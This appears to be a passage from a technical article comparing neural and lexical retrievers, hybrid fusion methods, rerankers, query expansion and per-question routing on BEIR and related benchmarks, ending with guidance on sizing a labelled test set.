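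Some of that gap probably comes from training data, since recent general-purpose models train on far more than MS MARCO. SPLADE-v3, ColBERTv2, DRAGON+ and RepLLaMA were all trained on MS MARCO, so comparing them is a fairer test of design. The first three are about the size of BERT and score within two points of each other on BEIR. RepLLaMA, with seven billion parameters, is only 2.6 points ahead of SPLADE-v3. All four beat BM25 on each of the 14 datasets except Touché-2020. BioASQ, with its gene and protein names, was not among the 14.

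NV-Embed-v2 is slow. On BEIR it took 159 milliseconds per query, against 37 for GTE-large, which scored 2.5 points lower. The times on the 2019 TREC set, 1,292 milliseconds for NV-Embed-v2 and 126 for SPLADE-v3, are less informative because they include loading the index, divided by only 43 queries. ColBERTv2 took 659 milliseconds per query on that set and 79 on MS MARCO's 6,980 questions, although both sets search the same passages.

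Models that take instructions may also retrieve less accurately if the instruction is poorly worded. KaLM-Embedding scored nine points lower on BEIR than its developers had reported, and Velev suspects the wording of the instruction was the cause. A developer without labelled questions has no way to notice such a loss.

### Why words and token vectors preserve exact matches

Suppose a question contains the name "Furset", and a 150-token passage mentions it once. Some dense retrievers, such as Contriever, average the token vectors of a passage, so the name's token makes up 1/150 of the average. The other tokens' vectors may also reflect the name a little, because the network processes the tokens together, but there is no guarantee that the average preserves it.

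A late-interaction retriever skips the averaging. With token vectors $q_i$ for the question and $d_j$ for the passage, its score is

$$s(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j \; q_i^{\top} d_j$$

If all vectors have length 1 and the question has six tokens, one of which is a name, a good match for the name contributes up to a sixth of the highest possible score, however long the passage is. A learned sparse retriever gets a similar effect by giving the name its own weight in the index.

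SPLADE and ColBERT match words less exactly than BM25 because they use BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces, so they split an unusual name into pieces that also occur in other names. Still, in Velev's test on DBPedia, where the task is to find an entity, SPLADE-v3 scored 45.1 and ColBERTv2 44.9, slightly above the much larger RepLLaMA (43.8) and clearly above DRAGON+ (41.5).

### Generating document identifiers

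A *generative retriever* is a language model trained to read a question and write the short identifier, such as the title, of the right document. It has no index of vectors or words. During search, a tree of valid identifiers restricts the model's output to documents that exist.

Generative retrievers also have problems with unfamiliar questions. *On the Robustness of Generative Retrieval Models* compared DPR with two of them on Wikipedia pages. When the training questions came from HotpotQA instead of Natural Questions, scores on Natural Questions fell from 53.9 to 41.2 for DPR, from 48.9 to 18.8 for the generative retriever based on BART, and from 57.6 to 33.4 for CorpusBrain, a generative retriever with extra pretraining for retrieval. The generative models held up better on TriviaQA, where a similar change lowered DPR's score by 32% and theirs by 21% and 26%. Spelling errors in claims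 from the FEVER dataset lowered DPR's score by 54% and the generative models' scores by 68% to 74%.

*ZEROGR* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reduced the weakness by training on 69 retrieval tasks. For a new collection, one model generates an identifier of six to eight words for each document, and another uses a description of the task to generate questions that the document could answer. The retriever then trains on the pairs of questions and identifiers. It averaged 48.1 on 11 BEIR datasets, above BM25's 42.4 but below E5-Mistral's 55.7. Some of its training tasks were also in BEIR. It needs more training for each new collection, and Sun and colleagues did not test it on collections of more than a million documents.

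### Combining two rankings

Velev found that retrievers often failed on different questions. For each retriever, he took the 10% of questions on which the first relevant text ranked lowest, then measured the overlap between these sets (shared questions divided by all questions in either set). On MS MARCO, the newer dense models had an overlap of about 0.5 with each other, so any two of them shared about two thirds of their hardest questions. Velev recommends combining retrievers from different families, but only after measuring the overlap, because retrievers from different families can still fail on the same questions. SPLADE-v3, for instance, did poorly on many of the same questions as the dense retrievers.

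*Hybrid search* usually combines BM25 with a dense retriever. The most common way to merge their results is *reciprocal rank fusion* (RRF), which uses only the ranks:

$$\text{RRF}(d) = \sum_{r} \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}_r(d)}$$

The sum runs over the retrievers, and a text missing from a retriever's list gets no score from that retriever. RRF needs no training and avoids comparing BM25 scores with cosine similarities, which are on different scales.

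Reciprocal rank fusion, which scores a text by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each list, can rank the wrong text first when only one retriever is right. Suppose someone searches for an error code, and BM25 ranks the only text that explains it first while the dense retriever ranks it 40th. That text scores 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264. A general text on error messages that ranks tenth in both lists scores 2/70 = 0.0286 and is placed above it. The right text would need to rank 22nd or better in the dense list to beat the general one. If the dense retriever missed the right text altogether, every text in the top 61 of both lists would outrank it.

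The alternative is to add the scores themselves. This method first rescales each retriever's scores to run from 0 to 1 over its top 100, then adds $\alpha$ times the dense score to $1-\alpha$ times the BM25 score. Suppose the text with the error code gets 1.0 from BM25 and 0.3 from the dense retriever, and the general text gets 0.2 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the right text ranks first, with 0.51 against 0.41, because the fused score includes the size of its lead in BM25.

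*The Fusion Tax* measured both methods on seven BEIR datasets, using BM25 and BGE-small, a small dense retriever. The table gives nDCG@10 (×100), with datasets ordered by how far the dense retriever leads BM25. The last two columns give the percentage of queries on which fusion scored lower than the dense retriever alone.

| Dataset | BM25 | Dense | RRF | Weighted scores (α = 0.7) | Worse with RRF | Worse with weighted scores |
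|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 41.4 | 59.5 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 32.9 | 19.1 |
| FiQA | 23.6 | 38.5 | 36.7 | 40.9 | 30.4 | 14.7 |
| Quora | 78.9 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 16.2 | 8.2 |
| SciFact | 66.5 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 73.1 | 15.3 | 10.0 |
| SCIDOCS | 15.8 | 19.7 | 19.5 | 20.7 | 27.6 | 20.9 |
| NFCorpus | 32.5 | 33.7 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 23.8 | 18.3 |
| TREC-COVID | 65.6 | 66.6 | 80.1 | 71.7 | 26.0 | 14.0 |

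RRF beat the dense retriever only on the two datasets where BM25 was about as good. The gain on TREC-COVID was 13.5 points. Weighted scores beat the dense retriever on all seven datasets, by 0.8 to 5.1 points, but made the results worse for 8% to 21% of queries.

RRF helps less when the dense retriever is stronger. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, it lowered the score on five datasets, by as much as 11 points on ArguAna, and its gain on TREC-COVID became a two-point loss. Combining weighted scores still helped on five of the seven datasets but lowered the score on ArguAna by 3.6 points.

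Fusion also only partly protects exact matches. On up to 7% of a dataset's queries, only BM25 had a relevant text in its top ten, so the dense retriever alone would have scored zero. On 87% to 95% of these queries, weighted fusion ranked the relevant texts lower than BM25 did.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, found a similar pattern on BRIGHT. Adding BM25's rescaled scores with equal weight raised SFR-Embedding-Mistral from 18.3 to 23.1 and BGE-large from 13.7 to 17.2. It lowered GTE-Qwen2 from 23.3 to 21.3 and ReasonIR from 24.1 to 21.2. They advise against fusion for retrievers that score above about 20 on BRIGHT. But they tested only seven retrievers, and a smaller weight for BM25 might have avoided some of the losses.

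For a developer with no labels, a dense weight of 0.6 or 0.7 is a reasonable default. When *The Fusion Tax* chose each dataset's weight using the other six datasets, scores were at most 1.4 points lower than with that dataset's best weight, except on TREC-COVID, where the score was 3.1 points lower.

### What a reranker can and cannot repair

A reranker can only reorder the texts it receives. TAS-B's average recall@100 on BEIR was 59%, so even a perfect reranker given its top 100 results would have missed about two in five relevant texts.

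*The Fusion Tax* tested one reranker, BGE-reranker-v2-m3, on the first 30 results. The reranker raised the dense retriever's score by 14.2 points on TREC-COVID, 4.2 on FiQA and 1.9 on SciFact, and made almost no difference on NFCorpus and Quora. On ArguAna, where the task is to retrieve counterarguments, it lowered the score by 11.6 points. A reranker can be out of distribution too, and one trained to find answers will tend to rank counterarguments lower.

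Reranking also made the choice of first retriever matter less. Final scores starting from the dense results and from the weighted fusion differed by at most 1.1 points on six datasets and by 1.8 points on TREC-COVID. Individual queries could still differ, however. On SciFact, weighted fusion did worse than the dense retriever on 30 queries before reranking. Reranking fixed 27 of these, but after reranking, fusion did worse on 17 others.

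On a workstation without a separate graphics card, reranking 30 texts took about 1.6 seconds per query, while adding BM25 to a dense retriever took one to four milliseconds. The reranking delay may matter little for an agent that already spends minutes on a question, and a reranker on top of BM25 helped a great deal on BrowseComp-Plus.

### Searching with a made-up answer

Query expansion changes the question instead of the results. In *HyDE* (hypothetical document embeddings), a language model writes a passage that might answer the question, and the dense retriever searches with that passage's vector. For "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", the model might write a paragraph about the villain Sauron. Mistakes in the paragraph don't necessarily matter, because the user never sees it and it only has to resemble a real answer. A related method, *query2doc*, adds the generated passage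 to the question and searches with BM25.

Velev tested both using Qwen2.5-7B to generate the text. HyDE used Contriever as its retriever. The table gives nDCG@10 (×100) for seven of the 14 BEIR datasets and the average over all 14.

| Dataset | Contriever | With HyDE | BM25 | With query2doc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 59.6 | 76.2 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| FEVER | 75.8 | 83.1 | 65.1 | 76.6 |
| Natural Questions | 49.8 | 55.8 | 30.5 | 42.5 |
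| FiQA | 33.0 | 33.3 | 23.6 | 24.1 |
| ArguAna | 44.6 | 44.7 | 39.7 | 39.8 |
| Quora | 86.5 | 84.3 | 78.9 | 76.0 |
| CQADupStack | 34.5 | 30.4 | 30.2 | 26.9 |
| Average of 14 | 46.4 | 49.8 | 42.7 | 46.2 |

Both methods lowered scores on Quora and CQADupStack, the two duplicate-question datasets, where the original question resembles the target more than a made-up answer does. Both helped most on Wikipedia facts and COVID-19, which Qwen2.5's training data probably covered. A company's internal documents would be harder, because the model would have to generate plausible content without having seen them in training. None of these datasets tests that case.

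On MS MARCO, HyDE lowered Contriever's MRR@10 from 33.7 to 30.2 on the ordinary test questions, but raised its nDCG@10 from 67.0 to 72.8 on the 2019 TREC questions, which have much more thorough relevance judgments. Some of the apparent loss may therefore come from HyDE retrieving relevant passages that nobody labelled.

Expanding queries with a language model's reasoning, which nearly doubled BM25's score on BRIGHT, has similar limits. Abdallah and colleagues tested reasoning written by five language models on 14 retrievers. GPT-4's reasoning raised the average score from 18.6 to 24.7, but on competition mathematics and LeetCode problems, reasoning from all five models lowered scores by two to four points. Abdallah and colleagues think the extra text only dilutes these questions, which are already precise. Reasoning from a weak model can also hurt a good retriever. GritLM's reasoning lowered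 GTE-Qwen2's score from 23.3 to 20.3.

### Choosing a retriever for each question

If retrievers fail on different questions, a system could try to pick the right one for each question. *RAGCompass* (Valentin Six, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this could improve answers. It tested five retrievers (BM25, SPLADE-v3, ColBERTv2, a dense retriever and the graph-based HippoRAG2) on four question-answering datasets. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question five times, once from each retriever's top five passages. Each answer received an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1.

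Llama answered 14.7% of the questions incorrectly whichever retriever supplied the passages. For another 66.7%, the two best retrievers were within 0.05 F1 of each other. The choice of retriever clearly mattered for the remaining 18.7%. Llama may have had the right passage for some of the 14.7% and still answered wrongly, so those failures can't all be attributed to retrieval.

On that 18.7% of questions, the best single retriever scored 0.278. Always picking the best of the five answers would have scored 0.751, though this somewhat overstates what is achievable because some answers score well by luck. RAGCompass, a small reranker trained to predict which set of passages will produce the best answer, reached 0.355. RRF reached 0.300 and a weighted mixture of the retrievers 0.320, so plain fusion achieved up to about half of RAGCompass's gain. Over all questions, RAGCompass improved on the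 best single retriever by only 0.023.

Three routers that used the question but not the passages did no better than always using the best retriever. One of them sent nearly every question to ColBERTv2. Six and colleagues suggest that the question alone says little about which retriever will do best. RAGCompass has to run all five retrievers, but its training carried over fairly well to new collections. When a dataset was left out of training, RAGCompass kept all of its gain on HotpotQA, 84% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 49% on MuSiQue. On Natural Questions, it had almost no gain even when that dataset was included in training.

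Easily computed signals did poorly elsewhere too. *The Fusion Tax* trained a classifier on 17 features, such as query length and the gap between the top two scores, to predict when the dense retriever alone would beat fusion. The classifier never beat fixed weights on a new dataset. One reason is that the same feature can predict opposite outcomes on different datasets. A clear winner in the dense ranking predicted that fusion would be safe on Quora but fail on TREC-COVID.

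A retriever's own scores do little to show when a search has failed. On BRIGHT, Abdallah and colleagues checked how often a successful search had a higher top score than a failed one. BM25 did best of the 14 retrievers on this measure, at 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Building a small test set

A few hundred labelled questions from the collection itself can settle many of these choices. They are enough to compare several retrievers, though far too few to train one. The procedure below mostly follows *The Fusion Tax*.

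1. Draw a random sample of real questions from users, since questions written from the passages would favour BM25, as SQuAD's do.
2. Run every system under consideration, including BM25 and any fused ranking, and merge their top-ten results.
3. Have people judge the merged results without seeing which system returned which text.
4. For each question, subtract one system's nDCG@10 from the other's, and average these differences.

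With $n$ questions, the 95% confidence interval around the average difference is about $\pm 1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. For BM25 versus the dense retriever, $s$ ranged from 0.17 to 0.36 on the seven datasets, so the interval is 3 to 7 points either way with 100 questions and 1.6 to 3.5 points with 400. *The Fusion Tax* recommends starting with 200 to 400 questions.

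A test needs more questions than the interval suggests. If the true difference is exactly as large as the half-width of the interval, the test will detect it only about half the time. To detect a difference $\delta$ 80% of the time, the standard formula is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

| True difference in nDCG@10 | Questions needed if s = 0.17 | Questions needed if s = 0.36 |
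|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 23 | 102 |
| 5 points | 91 | 407 |
| 2 points | 570 | 2,540 |
| 1 point | 2,270 | 10,200 |

A few hundred questions are therefore enough to identify a retriever that fails badly on the collection, but not to choose between two good ones. They may also be too few to decide how to fuse a dense retriever with BM25. *The Fusion Tax* advises weighted scores when the dense retriever leads BM25 by four points or more, and RRF when the two are about level (a one-point lead in its data). Telling those two cases apart takes roughly 250 to 1,130 questions. Comparing a dense retriever with the same retriever fused with BM25 usually takes fewer, because most questions score the same under both (75% of them on SciFact).

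An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that two systems are equally good, since the sample may be too small to detect a difference. A developer who tunes the fusion weight should tune it on some of the questions and measure the result on the rest.

A RAG system's generated answers are worth scoring on the same questions, because in the RAGCompass experiments, nDCG and answer F1 were highest for different retrievers on about 43% of queries.
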